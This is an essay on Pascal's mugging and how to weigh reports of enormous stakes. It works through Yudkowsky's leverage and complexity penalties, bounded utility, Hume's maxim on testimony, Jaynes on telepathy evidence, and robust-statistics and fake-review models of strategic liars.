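Yudkowsky says that he would react differently. If the sky tore open, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong, hand over the money and listen carefully to whatever the mugger said about estimating probabilities. He reasons that someone who gives a prior of 10^-100 to a possibility distinctive enough to write down in advance should not expect to meet evidence of 10^10 to 1 in its favour. If her priors are accurate, she should have to live about ten billion days before that happens. If she does meet such evidence, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 10^-90, but she should suspect that the evidence is weaker than it looks or that 10^-100 was a bad estimate.

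The mugger in *Pascal's Muggle* argues that if a torn sky would make Yudkowsky take the claim seriously, he can't give it a credence of 1/3^^^3 now. Suppose he thinks there is a 10^-12 chance of seeing such a sky, and that he would then give the claim a credence of 1 in 1,000. His credence today must be at least 10^-15, which is high enough that, with 3^^^3 lives at stake, the expected number of lives saved is still enormous.

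Yudkowsky admits that he is being incoherent and blames his limited computing power. A mathematician may give a theorem a 50 per cent chance, then learn of a lemma that implies it and give 90 per cent to the theorem and the lemma together. Her two estimates are incoherent, because two statements can't be more probable together than either is alone, but she made the first before she had seen what her axioms implied. Yudkowsky says he may likewise revise his prior if the mugger shows him the evidence, but not if the mugger only asks him to imagine it.

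The comparison doesn't seem to help Yudkowsky. The mathematician changes her estimate as soon as she thinks of the lemma, but he has already thought of the torn sky and decided how he would react to it. Limited computing power therefore no longer explains why his credence today should be so low. He also argues that he has to give most hypotheses tiny probabilities because the probabilities must add up to no more than 1. But nobody can consider anything like 10^(10^26) separate hypotheses, so this doesn't require probabilities anywhere near as low as 1/3^^^3.

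The advice to revise is sound for claims of ordinary size. The woman's one-in-a-million prior was a guess, so if an engineer shows her water coming through the wall of a dam, she should ask whether the guess was any good before she multiplies it by anything.

### Why complexity still matters

Someone who applies the leverage penalty consistently still needs another penalty. In *Pascal's Muggle*, one listener gives a credence of exactly 1/3^^^3 to the mugger's promise to save 3^^^3 people. The mugger points out that five dollars would then save one expected life, which is a good bargain. The listener asks whether the mugger would save 3^^^3/500 lives for a penny, and the mugger agrees. Under the penalty, the smaller promise is 500 times as credible, so the penny also buys one expected life.

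However, the number of lives he can expect to save is infinite, because the possibility of saving S lives contributes S × 1/S, or one life, for each of infinitely many values of S. Yudkowsky's solution is to multiply the leverage penalty by a complexity penalty. Each possibility then contributes an amount equal to its complexity penalty, and those amounts have a finite sum.

This also makes a bare promise nearly worthless. If the mugger's story takes 100 bits to describe (a number chosen for illustration), his promise is worth about 10^-30 of a life. But even the torn sky, with a likelihood ratio of a billion, raises the value of paying only to about 10^-21 of a life, so a listener who keeps to his prior refuses again. Paying would save one expected life only if the torn sky had a likelihood ratio of about 10^30.

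### Bystanders, long lives and chains

The penalty is really on being in a rare position, with or without influence. Suppose fifty people in the street overhear the mugger. He has asked them for nothing, so they have no influence over the 3^^^3 lives, and a penalty on influence alone would leave them free to believe him. But they have the same evidence as the man he is talking to, and it would be strange if they could reasonably believe the mugger when that man could not. Standing next to someone who decides the fate of 3^^^3 people is almost as rare as being that person. If each such decision has fifty witnesses, a random person is only fifty times more likely to be a witness than to be the person deciding. The penalty therefore applies to the witnesses too. It doesn't apply to the people saved, who can believe the rescue when they read about it in their history books, because nearly everybody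 in their world is in a position to read about it.

A mugger can also make a promise that involves no crowd. Bostrom's mugger offers Pascal a very long happy life, and counting people gives no reason to doubt that. Yudkowsky therefore has a version that counts points in a network of causes and effects. In a finite network, a randomly chosen point has at most a 100/X chance of being in a unique position to affect X others. Each moment of a long life takes up at least one point, so the penalty applies to Pascal's conversation in the alley, which supposedly decides what happens in all the later moments. (Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's number too small to cause trouble anyway, since he would give less than a 1 in 10^18 chance that a random person runs the world.)

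The penalty is harder to apply to a single moment of pleasure 3^^^3 times as good as an ordinary one. It applies only if such a pleasure needs a correspondingly enormous brain. That may be true, but it is a claim about how minds work and doesn't follow from counting.

A commenter under *Pascal's Muggle* imagines simulations of human history that run one after another. The man running them approaches a few people in each, and anyone who pays him $5 spares one person in each of the next googolplex simulations a speck of dust in the eye. Perhaps one person in a billion gets this offer, so this much influence is far more common than one in a googolplex. The counting argument can deal with this version. If nearly everyone refuses, people far along the series suffer the dust from a googolplex of earlier refusals. Each of them gets far more than one speck, which breaks the rule that only a few decisions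 affect any one person.

But a small change to the story defeats the penalty. Suppose the series continues only as long as everyone who is asked pays. Each person can then prevent all the later simulations by refusing, and in a long enough series at least half of these people have a googolplex lives depending on their decision. Yudkowsky's definitions exclude this case because a vast number of decisions affect the same lives, but they don't make it improbable. Only the complexity penalty does that, and it is small because the story is short.

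Choosing a policy in advance protected Russell's Pascal from some muggers, but here it causes a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 copies of the woman exist, and a mugger will approach one of them and kill the other 999 unless she pays. The copy he approaches can reason that she had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being chosen and discount his story accordingly. But if the copies settle on a policy beforehand, a policy of paying saves 999 lives whichever copy he chooses, so that discount no longer applies. With 3^^^3 copies, paying is the best policy even if the story is extremely improbable.

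### Is the penalty just convenient?

Another commenter called the penalty a clever patch over two theories that do not work together, one of belief and one of choice, and urged Yudkowsky to find out which was wrong. A third asked why a decision theory should limit which physical worlds are possible.

Yudkowsky replies that the two penalties can at least both be true. He describes a multiverse in which every mathematically possible world exists. Each world has an amount of reality that halves with every extra bit in its program, and that amount is divided among all the points in the world's network of causes. Someone who didn't know where she was in this multiverse would be right to apply both penalties. He doesn't claim that the multiverse exists, and he calls its substance "magical reality fluid" to remind himself that he is confused about it. The description shows that the penalties are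 consistent, but it isn't evidence that they are correct.

The charge of convenience is fair against one of Yudkowsky's two arguments. The counting argument doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and even someone who cared only about himself could accept it. But Yudkowsky also argues that his credence must be around 1/3^^^3 because he refuses to pay, and because his expected utilities would not converge otherwise. Here he is inferring a belief from what he wants to do. He also assumes that 3^^^3 lives matter 3^^^3 times as much as one, and he could drop that assumption instead of adopting such a low credence.

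### Putting a limit on value

Utility is bounded if there is a level it can't exceed, however good the outcome. If the mugger's target has bounded utility, he eventually can't add much to the value of his offer by promising more, so her credence in his promises doesn't have to fall indefinitely.

Many people's preferences seem to have this form. Suppose humanity can either grow into a civilisation of 10^100 happy people, or take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 10^102 happy people and a 90 per cent chance of immediate extinction. If value is proportional to the number of people, the gamble has ten times the expected value, yet surely most people would think it mad to take it. A leverage penalty can't explain their choice, because the example involves no stranger whose claims they might doubt and no tiny probability.

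If someone wouldn't give up $5 for a one-in-10^30 chance of any benefit whatever, then her utility is bounded, because an unbounded utility function would include some prize large enough to make her pay. Yudkowsky's nervousness about paying at odds of 10^9/3^^^3 may therefore come from bounded utility rather than from a problem with his probabilities. One commenter under *Pascal's Muggle* suggests why his utility might be bounded. A brain with about 10^10 neurons has far fewer than 3^^^3 possible states, so most of the people saved would be duplicates, and the commenter isn't sure that he cares much about duplicates. Even so, the number of possible states has billions of digits, so a mugger could still promise to save an enormous number of distinct people.

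*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argues against infinite utility. For any act, we can conceive of a god who rewards it infinitely, so every act would have infinite expected utility, including giving all one's money to an organisation called Effective Evil. This is a good reason to reject infinite rewards, but someone can reject them and still value each additional life as much as the last.

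One objection to a bound on utility is that enormous losses may hardly matter. If 3^^^3 people will survive in any case, the deaths of far more than that might make almost no difference to someone already close to her limit. Defenders answer that a utility function only describes how much a person cares, and nobody has to care in proportion to the numbers. That seems acceptable when she is choosing for herself, but less so when other people's lives are at stake, since each victim loses as much however many others there are.

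Bounded utility is also little use against ordinary fraud. If a stranger claims a million instead of a thousand, even the larger number is far below any plausible limit. Under the leverage penalty, he gains nothing by claiming the larger number.

### Low credence as a starting assumption

Another option is to keep unbounded utility and simply start with a prior that falls in proportion to the stake and is zero for infinite stakes. Critics call this dogmatism because the extreme confidence seems to rest on a dislike of the alternative. According to a recent defence, no evidence supports this prior, but the same is true of every prior.

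Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. Someone who began by treating every sequence of 100 tosses as equally likely must still give heads a 50 per cent chance on the next toss. To learn from experience, she has to assume in advance that orderly sequences are more likely than disorderly ones. She can't justify this assumption by its past success without arguing in a circle. She adopts it because she could not learn or plan without it, and a dogmatist gives the same reason for his low credence in enormous stakes.

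The dogmatist rejects the argument that he must pay for a vast benefit just because he can't rule it out. But he will take a long shot if someone gives him good reason to think that the chance, though small, is real. For example, he can vote in a close election among N people, because he has evidence that his chance of deciding it is around 1/N.

However, usefulness is a weak reason to choose one prior over another. One could learn just as well with a prior that favoured simple hypotheses but made an exception for a single complicated one. The preference for simplicity also leads to predictions that can be tested every day, whereas nobody will ever count how many people really controlled a googolplex lives. The dogmatist's position is easier to defend at ordinary scales, because someone could check how many of the people who said that 1,000 lives depended on a payment were right. No such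 check supports the zero probability he assigns to claims of infinite stakes.

### What a liar can still do

Once the stake cancels out, the woman's decision depends on the likelihood ratio, so the stranger can try to raise that instead of the stake. But the ratio is low if many liars produce the same evidence, however impressive it looks.

Suppose ten billion people each have one ticket in a lottery with a single winner, and an official visits the winner at home. If nobody ever impersonated an official, a visit would prove that the person visited had won, despite odds of ten billion to one against it. But if pranksters dressed as officials visit one person in a million, there are 10,000 false visits and one genuine one, so anyone visited should put their chance of having won at about 1 in 10,000. With ten times as many false visits, the chance would be about 1 in 100,000.

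The woman with $100 needs a likelihood ratio above 100 to justify paying the stranger. Suppose he shows her a letter from a hospital, and she thinks such a letter is 200 times more likely if his story is true. She expects to save 0.2 lives, so she pays him. If forged letters are so common that the ratio is really 2, her payment saves only 0.002 lives in expectation, a fiftieth of what the charity would have saved with the money.

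She can't protect herself by treating all evidence as a possible forgery. Yudkowsky describes people who accept without question that a claim has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, then find a clever reason to doubt every piece of evidence that might outweigh those odds. They are Muggles too, and the engineer at the dam could never convince them.

Revising the prior exposes her to another danger. If she keeps to the leverage penalty, faked evidence that she takes to have a likelihood ratio of 1,000 makes paying worth one expected life, however large the stranger's number. But if the evidence surprises her so much that she abandons her prior and gives a credence of 1 in 1,000 to whatever he says next, paying is worth 1,000 expected lives when he claims a million are at stake, and a million when he claims a billion. A liar who can surprise her once therefore has reason to name the largest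 number he can.

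## Does the size of a claim count against the person who makes it?

A leverage penalty makes a large stake improbable whoever reports it. But the woman with $100 may also learn something about the stranger from the number he names, since only someone inventing a story can choose the figure. If liars name large numbers more often than honest people do, a large number is a reason to distrust whoever names it.

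### Hume's maxim

The philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument for distrusting improbable reports in his essay "Of Miracles" (1748). He imagines being told by someone that they saw a dead man come back to life. Hume asks whether it is more probable that this person "should either deceive or be deceived" or that the event happened, and he rejects whichever would be the greater miracle. His general maxim is that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event it reports.

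In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, Millican applies Hume's maxim to events that are merely improbable, and it works for a yes-or-no medical test. Suppose one person in a million has a certain condition, and the test is wrong once in 1,000 times whether or not the person has it. Among a billion people, the test will correctly identify 999 of the 1,000 who have the condition and wrongly identify about a million who don't, so only about one positive result in 1,000 is true. For a positive result to be more likely true than false, the test would have to be wrong less than once in a million times, which is what Hume's maxim requires. People often look only at a test's accuracy and forget how rare the condition is, a mistake Millican credits Hume with having implicitly identified.

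### The careless newspaper

Hume's maxim fails for a lottery. In Millican's example, a newspaper clerk takes down the winning number by telephone. He gets it right 99 times in 100 and otherwise writes down a wrong number at random. There are 10,000 tickets, and the paper prints 4172. The paper is wrong one time in 100, but ticket 4172 had only one chance in 10,000 of winning. By the maxim, the ticket's owner should not believe the report, even though it is 99% likely to be right.

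She should be 99 per cent confident that she has won. The probability that her ticket wins and the paper prints her number is 0.99 in 10,000. For the paper to print her number falsely, another ticket has to win, and the clerk has to make a mistake and happen to choose 4172 from the 9,999 wrong numbers. The probability of all this is 0.01 in 10,000.

Hume mistakenly compared the probability of the event with that of any error, when only an error that produces this particular report matters. Millican therefore revises the maxim. For a report to make an improbable event more likely than not, a false report of that event must be less probable than the event itself. To apply this, we need to know how often people falsely report such events, which is partly a question for psychology.

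In his 1767 reply to Hume, Richard Price held that a witness who is wrong one time in ten gives a nine-in-ten probability to whatever he reports, however improbable it was before. If Price were right, the stranger would be as believable when he claimed that a million lives were at stake as when he claimed that one was. *The Reliability of Witnesses and Testimony to the Miraculous* criticises the similar practice of using a single figure for each witness's reliability, a practice that goes back to a formula by Condorcet.

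Price's rule gives the right answer for the lottery, but only because every ticket is equally likely to win and the clerk's mistakes are spread evenly among them. Millican also describes a draw with four unequally likely results, where the newspaper's errors are split evenly among the three wrong ones. Suppose each result is 100 times less likely than the one before it, and the paper prints each wrong result one time in 100. A report of the most common result is then almost certainly true, while a report of the next is true slightly less than half the time. A report of the rarest is true only about one time in 10,000, because the newspaper prints that result by mistake far more often than the draw produces it.

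McGrew (2025) argues in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that reporting an improbable event does not lower a witness's credibility if the event was improbable only because it was so specific, such as a particular ticket winning a fair lottery. It is less probable that exactly 1,347 lives depend on the $100 than that more than a thousand do. But if the stranger says 1,347, his precision does not count against him as long as a liar is no more likely than an honest man to give that number.

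The number would count against the clerk if liars favoured it. Suppose he names his brother's ticket, number 7, whenever he gives a false report. Ticket 7 is as likely to win as ticket 4172, but a report that it has won is true only about one time in 100. A claim that a million lives are at stake may deserve the same suspicion if it is the sort of claim someone would make up to get $100.

### One tall story and several

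Hume's defenders have tried to show that improbability alone can discredit a witness. McGrew's *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* discusses an example from one of them, Robert Fogelin. A man named Henry says he met Woody Allen in a bookshop, sat next to Desmond Tutu on a flight to London and got stuck in a lift with Cindy Crawford. Each story is believable alone, but as the list grows, his friends stop believing any of them. Fogelin concludes that when a report is improbable enough, for whatever reason, we should doubt the witness and dismiss the report.

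McGrew calculates what Henry's friends should believe. She gives a 1 per cent probability to each meeting and a 1 per cent probability to Henry being an extravagant liar. She assumes that he has an 80 per cent chance of telling a story if the meeting happened or if he is a liar, and that he never tells it otherwise. After his first story, the probability that the meeting happened and the probability that he is a liar both rise to just over 50 per cent, so the story is evidence both for the meeting and against his honesty. Both probabilities can rise because his friends had thought each possibility unlikely, and the story shows that at least one is true.

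After his second story, Henry is 99 per cent likely to be a liar. The probability of the first meeting falls back to about 2 per cent, and that of the second rises from 1 per cent to only about 2 per cent. After a third story, he is almost certainly a liar, and the meetings are barely more probable than if he had said nothing. This happens because his being a liar explains all the stories, while each meeting explains only one. The stranger would lose credibility in the same way if he came back every week with a new emergency. But a claim about a million lives is still only one story, so Henry's case gives no reason to ignore it completely.

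Testimony may still leave an event very improbable. If the meeting had a prior probability of one in a million and McGrew's other figures stayed the same, Henry's story would raise that probability only to about 1 in 10,000, and he would be about 99.99 per cent likely to be a liar. His word multiplies the odds of the meeting by 100 with either this prior or McGrew's. The multiplier depends on how likely he was to tell the story falsely, which in this model does not depend on how improbable the story is.

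This helps with the dispute between Earman and Hume's defenders. In *Hume's Abject Failure*, Earman holds that any adequate theory of evidence must allow that testimony could make even a walk on water credible, although most actual reports of such things, and perhaps all, deserve little credit. McGrew's model supports him on the principle, since a witness with a one-in-100-million chance of being a liar would make the one-in-a-million meeting about 99 per cent probable. Hume's defenders can reasonably answer that nobody knows a stranger to be that honest.

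### Telepathy or trickery

The physicist E. T. Jaynes explains why even spectacular evidence may not help. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, he considers a report that Gloria Stewart guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly. By luck alone she should have got about 7,420, give or take 77. If telepathy and luck were the only possible explanations, anyone who had not thought telepathy especially improbable should now give it a probability that starts with more than 100 nines after the decimal point.

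But Mrs Stewart might have used a small mirror, or the experimenters might have left out her bad days, made up the results or kept careless records. Jaynes calls all of these deception, whether or not anyone intended it. If deception could produce the reported score as easily as telepathy could, the score does nothing to favour one over the other:

P(telepathy | report) / P(deception | report) = P(telepathy) / P(deception)

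Jaynes's prior for telepathy is about 10^-10. If the prior for all forms of deception together is 1 in 1,000 (a figure chosen for illustration), the report can raise the probability of telepathy to at most about 1 in 10 million. A more impressive score would not raise it further if deception could produce that score just as easily. To persuade Jaynes, the experimenters would have to make deception less probable than telepathy.

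Jaynes adds that sensational data have the opposite of their intended effect, and he cites a remark by Laplace that people who recount miracles reduce the belief they hope to inspire. This claim is too strong for the case he describes. With these figures, the report makes telepathy about a thousand times more probable than before, but its probability remains negligible because deception has become almost certain. The report would lower the probability of telepathy only if such a report were less likely when telepathy was real than when it was not.

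People who reason correctly may therefore disbelieve someone who is telling the truth. This happened to Jaynes when he and G. L. Bretthorst found a method of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. He thinks other researchers would have believed them at once if they had claimed a 50 per cent improvement. But people found it easier to believe that the two were charlatans, until Jaynes and Bretthorst gave away their programs and let doubters try the method on their own data. Educated people in Laplace's youth likewise dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky, and changed their minds only after a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments that scientists could study.

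### Numbers picked to be large

One reply to Pascal's mugging is that the size of the number is itself a reason to doubt the mugger. If people paid whoever made the largest threat, muggers would compete to name the largest number. The larger the number, the more likely it is that the mugger picked it for its size, and the probability that he is telling the truth approaches zero as the number grows.

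However, that alone does not protect the receiver, because the probability that a claim is true has to fall at least as fast as the stake rises. Whether it does depends partly on how often honest people have such stakes to report. Suppose one in ten honest reports concerns 10 lives, one in 100 concerns 100 lives, and so on up to 10 billion, and the rest concern a single life. Suppose also that 1 per cent of senders are liars who have no lives to save and who claim each of the ten sizes from 10 to 10 billion equally often.

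Out of a million reports, 10,000 then come from liars, and 1,000 of those claim that 10,000 lives are at stake. 99 honest reports make the same claim. A receiver who hears it should therefore give it a probability of about 9 per cent, which makes her estimate of the lives at stake about 900. The middle row of the table gives her estimates for three claims. The other rows make the same assumptions about liars but make large stakes more or less common in honest reports.

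| Share of honest reports that concern S lives | 100 lives claimed | 10,000 lives claimed | 1 million lives claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in √S | 99 | about 9,100 | about 500,000 |
| 1 in S | 91 | about 900 | about 990 |
| 1 in S² | 9 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

In the middle row, the receiver's estimate stays below 990 lives however large the claim, but it does not fall to zero. Larger stakes are rarer in proportion to their size, so the honest reports of any given size involve 990,000 lives in total. The receiver cannot tell these reports from the 1,000 false ones of the same size, so she averages over all of them, and 990,000 lives divided among more than 1,000 reports is always less than 990 per report.

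With an estimate of 990 lives, the woman should still pay, since a charity would save only 0.1 lives with her $100. The estimate is that high because 99 per cent of the senders are honest. If 10 per cent of them lied, the limit would be 90 lives, and if all but one in 10,000 lied, it would be about 0.001. In that last case she should give the money to the charity, whatever number the stranger named.

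When honest reports of large stakes are even rarer, as in the bottom row, a claim of a million lives raises her estimate much less than a claim of 100 does. In the top row, where such reports are more common, her estimate keeps growing with the size of the claim, and a claim of 100 million lives would raise it to about nine million. Liars name every size equally often in all three rows, so her credence falls only because honest reports of large stakes are rare. She therefore needs to know about the world as well as about liars, such as how often 10,000 lives really depend on one person's $100.

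In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, a stranger promises to repay a dollar with $10 tomorrow. It would be odd to put the chance that he pays below one in a million, since some people who say such things are honest. Yet the chance must fall at least as fast as the promised sum grows. The middle row shows that a receiver can meet both conditions. She gives a claim of 100 lives a probability of 91 per cent, but for very large claims her credence falls almost exactly in inverse proportion to the claim's size, S.

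A large number counts more heavily against the mugger if liars prefer large numbers. Suppose half the liars in the middle row always claim 10 billion lives, the largest size available, while the other half choose evenly as before. A claim of 10 billion then yields an estimate of about 180 lives, while a claim of a million yields nearly 2,000 because fewer liars now make it. The mugger now does worse by naming the largest number, although a liar who realised this would switch to a smaller one.

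Some who make this argument go further and conclude that a large enough threat makes the harm less probable than if the mugger had said nothing. They compare the threat to a failed search for evidence that a theory predicts. But if the mugger would say the same thing whether or not the lives were at stake, his words don't change the probability. They would lower it only if someone with such powers were less likely to say them than someone without.

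That might be true of the mugger, as Hiller and Hasan argued. But it requires that a man with such powers be less likely to make this kind of threat than a man without them, and very few people without them make one. It is much harder to believe of the engineer at the dam, because an engineer who has found a crack is more likely to warn the town than one who hasn't. His warning therefore makes a flood more probable, even if he greatly overstates how many people would drown.

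## How should reports be weighed when some of them come from adversaries?

Most of the liars in those tables spread their claims over ten sizes without considering which would work best. A cleverer liar would learn how the receiver discounts claims and choose the size of his claim accordingly. Statisticians have a model that covers this kind of liar. They developed it because a few data points are often wrong in ways nobody foresaw.

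Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a reprint of a paper from 1964, estimates a quantity from observations that come from a mixture of two sources:

F = (1 − ε)G + εH

A fraction 1 − ε of the reports follow a distribution G that the statistician understands, such as normal errors around the true value. The rest come from an unknown distribution H and may take any value. Their fraction, ε, is called the contamination share.

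*Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (Donoho and Montanari, 2015) describes Huber's approach as a game in which the statistician chooses an estimation method and "nature" chooses the contaminating distribution, H, to make that method perform as badly as possible. The statistician therefore looks for the method whose worst performance is least bad. A mugger, unlike nature, has a real interest in spoiling the data.

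### One bad report in seven

Suppose seven people who know a valley estimate how many would drown if its dam burst. They say 80, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 120, so the mean and the median are both 100. Replace the person who said 80 with a liar who says a million. The mean jumps to about 143,000, and he could push it as high as he liked. The median moves to 105 and stays there whether he says a thousand or a googolplex.

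The statistician Frank Hampel introduced two ways to measure this difference. The breakdown point, as Donoho and Montanari define it, is the smallest fraction of gross errors that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. A single liar can do this to the mean. In the valley, three liars could raise the median only to 120, the highest honest estimate, but four could raise it without limit. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) explains Hampel's other measure, the influence function, as the effect on the estimate of a tiny amount of contamination at a single value. For the mean, this effect grows in proportion to the false value's distance from the truth, while for the median it soon stops growing.

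Huber's estimators fall between the mean and the median. They count small errors in full and cap large ones at a fixed size. If the cap is 20, the valley's estimate with one liar comes to about 107, because his report of a million, like a report of 1,000, counts as only 20 more than the estimate.

Collecting more reports does not remove the liars' effect. According to *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024), if a fraction ε of n reports is contaminated and ε is less than a fifth, the median's error is of order 1/√n + ε, and no method does better by more than a constant factor. Only the first term shrinks as n grows. If honest errors are normal and 10 per cent of a very large group name enormous numbers, the median ends up 0.14 standard deviations too high. The error rises to almost one standard deviation with 40 per cent liars and about two with 49 per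 cent. If half the group are liars, they can push the median up without limit.

Donoho and Montanari note that Huber assumed errors are distributed symmetrically around the truth, in which case overestimates and underestimates balance in the long run. But a fundraiser who invents stakes has no reason to invent small ones as often as large ones, so the errors in those claims need not balance.

### One report against a prior

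The median doesn't help a receiver who has only one report, because the median of one number is that number. But she also has a prior, and when it disagrees with the report, she can ask which of the two to discount.

Suppose she thinks about 100 people live below the dam, and her uncertainty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. An engineer gives her a figure, and she expects his error to be normal with the same standard deviation. If he says 200, Bayes' rule gives her an estimate of 150, which is five standard deviations from both her original estimate and his figure. *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* (2020) calls this situation conflict and objects that neither the prior nor the observation suggests the resulting estimate.

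She gets a different answer if one of the two distributions has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rare only slowly. The table shows her estimate when she replaces one normal distribution with a Cauchy distribution, which has the same general shape but much heavier tails. (The Cauchy distributions here have a scale of 10.)

| What has the heavy tail | Engineer says 120 | Engineer says 200 | Engineer says 1,100 |
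|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 110 | 150 | 600 |
| his errors | 107 | 102 | 100.2 |
| her prior | 113 | 198 | 1,099.8 |

In the middle row, she discounts the engineer's report more and more as it becomes more extreme, until she is back to what she believed before. Bruno de Finetti described this effect in 1961. According to *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013), Dawid gave conditions in 1973 under which a posterior expectation returns to its prior value, and O'Hagan generalised his work in 1979 using the idea of outlier-prone distributions. In the bottom row, she discounts her prior instead of the report. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2021) studies heavy-tailed priors that lose influence when the data contradict them.

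When the two distributions conflict, the one with the heavier tail has less influence on her belief, because it makes a large surprise less improbable. If the report is 1,100, either the engineer has made an enormous error or her prior was wrong by an enormous amount, and she should favour whichever is less unlikely. This is the comparison in Millican's revised maxim, applied to a continuous quantity instead of a single event. If both distributions are Cauchy with the same scale, her belief splits into two equal peaks, one near 100 and one near 1,100.

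So the receiver cannot assume heavy-tailed errors merely to get a cautious answer. That assumption is right for a mugger, because people do say wildly false things about what is at stake. But if she made it about an instrument that is hardly ever wrong by much, she would ignore the extreme readings she most needed.

If she has several reports and must also learn how large ordinary errors are, one wild report can lead her to conclude that all of them are unreliable. *Bayesian Robustness to Outliers in Linear Regression and Ratio Estimation* (2016) distinguishes partial robustness, where outliers keep a significant but limited influence, from a stronger form, where the posterior approaches the one she would have reached without the outliers. Gagnon, Desgagné and Bédard (2016), in *A New Bayesian Approach to Robustness Against Outliers in Linear Regression*, obtain the stronger form with "super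 heavy-tailed" errors, whose extreme values become rare even more slowly than a Cauchy distribution's.

These models assume that errors follow a fixed distribution, whatever the receiver does. But a liar who knew that the receiver was using the middle row would say about 125 instead of 1,100, because that would raise her estimate by seven or eight people, the most that any report can. If every liar says 125, the receiver should trust that number less than the model implies, and the liars should then choose a different one.

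### A cap on belief

To see where the liars settle, suppose that honest senders make up a share 1 − ε of all senders and report their true stake, S. The rest are adversaries who have nothing at stake and want the receiver's estimate to be as high as possible. She knows this, and her estimate after any report is the average true stake among the senders who make it. (This model is an original illustration, though published models share its form.)

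Let c be the highest estimate that the receiver forms after any report. Adversaries make only claims that produce this estimate, so they never claim less than c, and she can fully believe any claim below c. If only honest senders made a claim above c, she would believe it and her estimate would exceed c, which is impossible. Adversaries must therefore make each such claim too, just often enough to bring her estimate down to c.

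If f(S) is the frequency of stake S among honest senders and a(S) is the share of all senders who are adversaries claiming S, then

S × (1 − ε)f(S) / [(1 − ε)f(S) + a(S)] = c

which gives a(S) = (1 − ε)f(S) × (S − c)/c. Adding this up over every S above c has to account for all the adversaries, so

ε/(1 − ε) = E[max(S − c, 0)] / c

where E is the average over honest senders. The right-hand side falls as c rises, so only one value of c satisfies the equation. That value is the belief cap. The receiver believes any report up to c and treats every larger one as if it were c.

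The table gives the cap for three distributions of honest stakes. In the exponential case, large stakes quickly become very rare. In the Pareto cases, the smallest stake is 1, and the share of stakes above S is 1/S² or 1/S^1.1.

| Honest stakes | Average honest stake | Cap if ε = 0.1% | Cap if ε = 1% | Cap if ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 2 | 32 | 10 | 3 |
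| Pareto, exponent 1.1 | 11 | 4,300 | 530 | 60 |

The cap depends at least as much on how common large stakes are as on how common liars are. With 1 per cent liars, the cap is about 3.4 in the exponential case and about 530 in the last row.

Above the cap, the probability that a sender is honest is c/S, so a claim ten times the cap is true one time in ten. Her credence therefore falls in inverse proportion to the claim, the rate that Branwen recommended and that the leverage penalty produces. Here the rate results from the liars' choices, which gives her the kind of reason for it that Hiller and Hasan's Pascal lacked.

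The liars who chose each of ten sizes equally often could bring the receiver's estimate close to 990 lives when they made up 1 per cent of senders. If the same liars tried to get the highest estimate, every claim of 1,000 lives or more would produce an estimate of about 710. The highest estimate they can get is lower because none of them now claims 10 or 100 lives, so more of the large claims are lies.

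Even with a cap, the woman may give away her $100. If the stakes are in lives, she should pay when c is above the 0.1 lives that a charity would save, and with 1 per cent liars c is far above that in every row. But most strangers who ask for money in this way may be lying. With the middle distribution and 99 per cent liars, c is 0.02 lives and she should refuse. Once half the senders are liars, that distribution's cap is no higher than the smallest honest stake, so she treats all claims alike, whatever the size of the stakes.

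If honest stakes have an infinite mean, as they do with a Pareto exponent of 1 or less, there is no finite cap on the receiver's estimate. For any proposed cap c, the honest stakes above c still have an infinite average, and there are too few adversaries to bring her estimate down to c. A limit on real stakes restores the cap. With an exponent of 1, 1 per cent liars and no stake above 10 billion lives, the cap is about 1,550 lives. A receiver who accepts no such limit still has a cap if she combines a leverage penalty with a complexity penalty, but neither penalty is enough alone.

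The model also assumes that adversaries want the highest possible estimate. Someone who wants only the $100 would be content with any claim that gets him paid, so the model would not determine which one he makes. And if some liars are exaggerating a smaller but real stake, treating all their claims as worthless makes the cap too low.

### Published models with the same shape

The equation for the cap also appears in Huber's problem. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, give a formula for the point, b, beyond which Huber's method caps an error. For a standard normal error Z, it can be rearranged as

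ε/(1 − ε) = E[max(|Z| − b, 0)] / b

which is the equation above with |Z| in place of S. For 1 per cent contamination, b is about 1.95 standard deviations. Nature's worst choice of H differs in detail from the adversaries' choice of claims, but in both problems the damage comes from beyond the cutoff.

The closest published counterpart is a model of online reviews in *Fake Reviews* (Glazer, Herrera and Perry, 2020). With probability q, a reviewer is honest and truthfully reports his experience on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise he is a fake who wants readers to think the product is good. In the only equilibrium, the fake picks a random score above a cutoff, choosing higher scores more often, so that all scores above the cutoff have the same effect on readers.

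In one example, three reviewers in four are honest and readers start with a 50 per cent credence that the product is good. The cutoff is two-thirds of the way up the scale. Every review above it raises readers' credence to 67 per cent, even the best possible review, which would make them certain if there were no fakes. The more fakes there are, the lower the cutoff. Readers still learn something on average as long as there is any chance that a reviewer is honest.

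Glazer and colleagues also consider a site that deletes extreme reviews or merges them with others. This leaves readers worse off, because fake reviewers adapt and make the remaining honest reviews less informative. By the same logic, ignoring every claim of more than a thousand lives would encourage liars to claim 999. But the site in their model has only the review itself to go on. A site that could identify paid reviewers would have a better basis for filtering.

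*Fake Experts* (Lahr and Winkelmann, 2019) describes a judge who hears several witnesses, some of whom may have ties to the defendant. Partisan witnesses imitate the honest witnesses with the strongest evidence, so the judge limits how much any single statement can count in either direction. Within those limits, honest witnesses say exactly what they believe, even though they are free to distort the truth. When partisans are common enough, the limits become so tight that each witness can only vote for one side.

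Knapp finds in *Fake reviews and naive consumers* that real reviewers who write strategically do not always tell the truth. The model also includes consumers who don't know that fake reviews exist, and a cap doesn't protect them because they don't know they need one.

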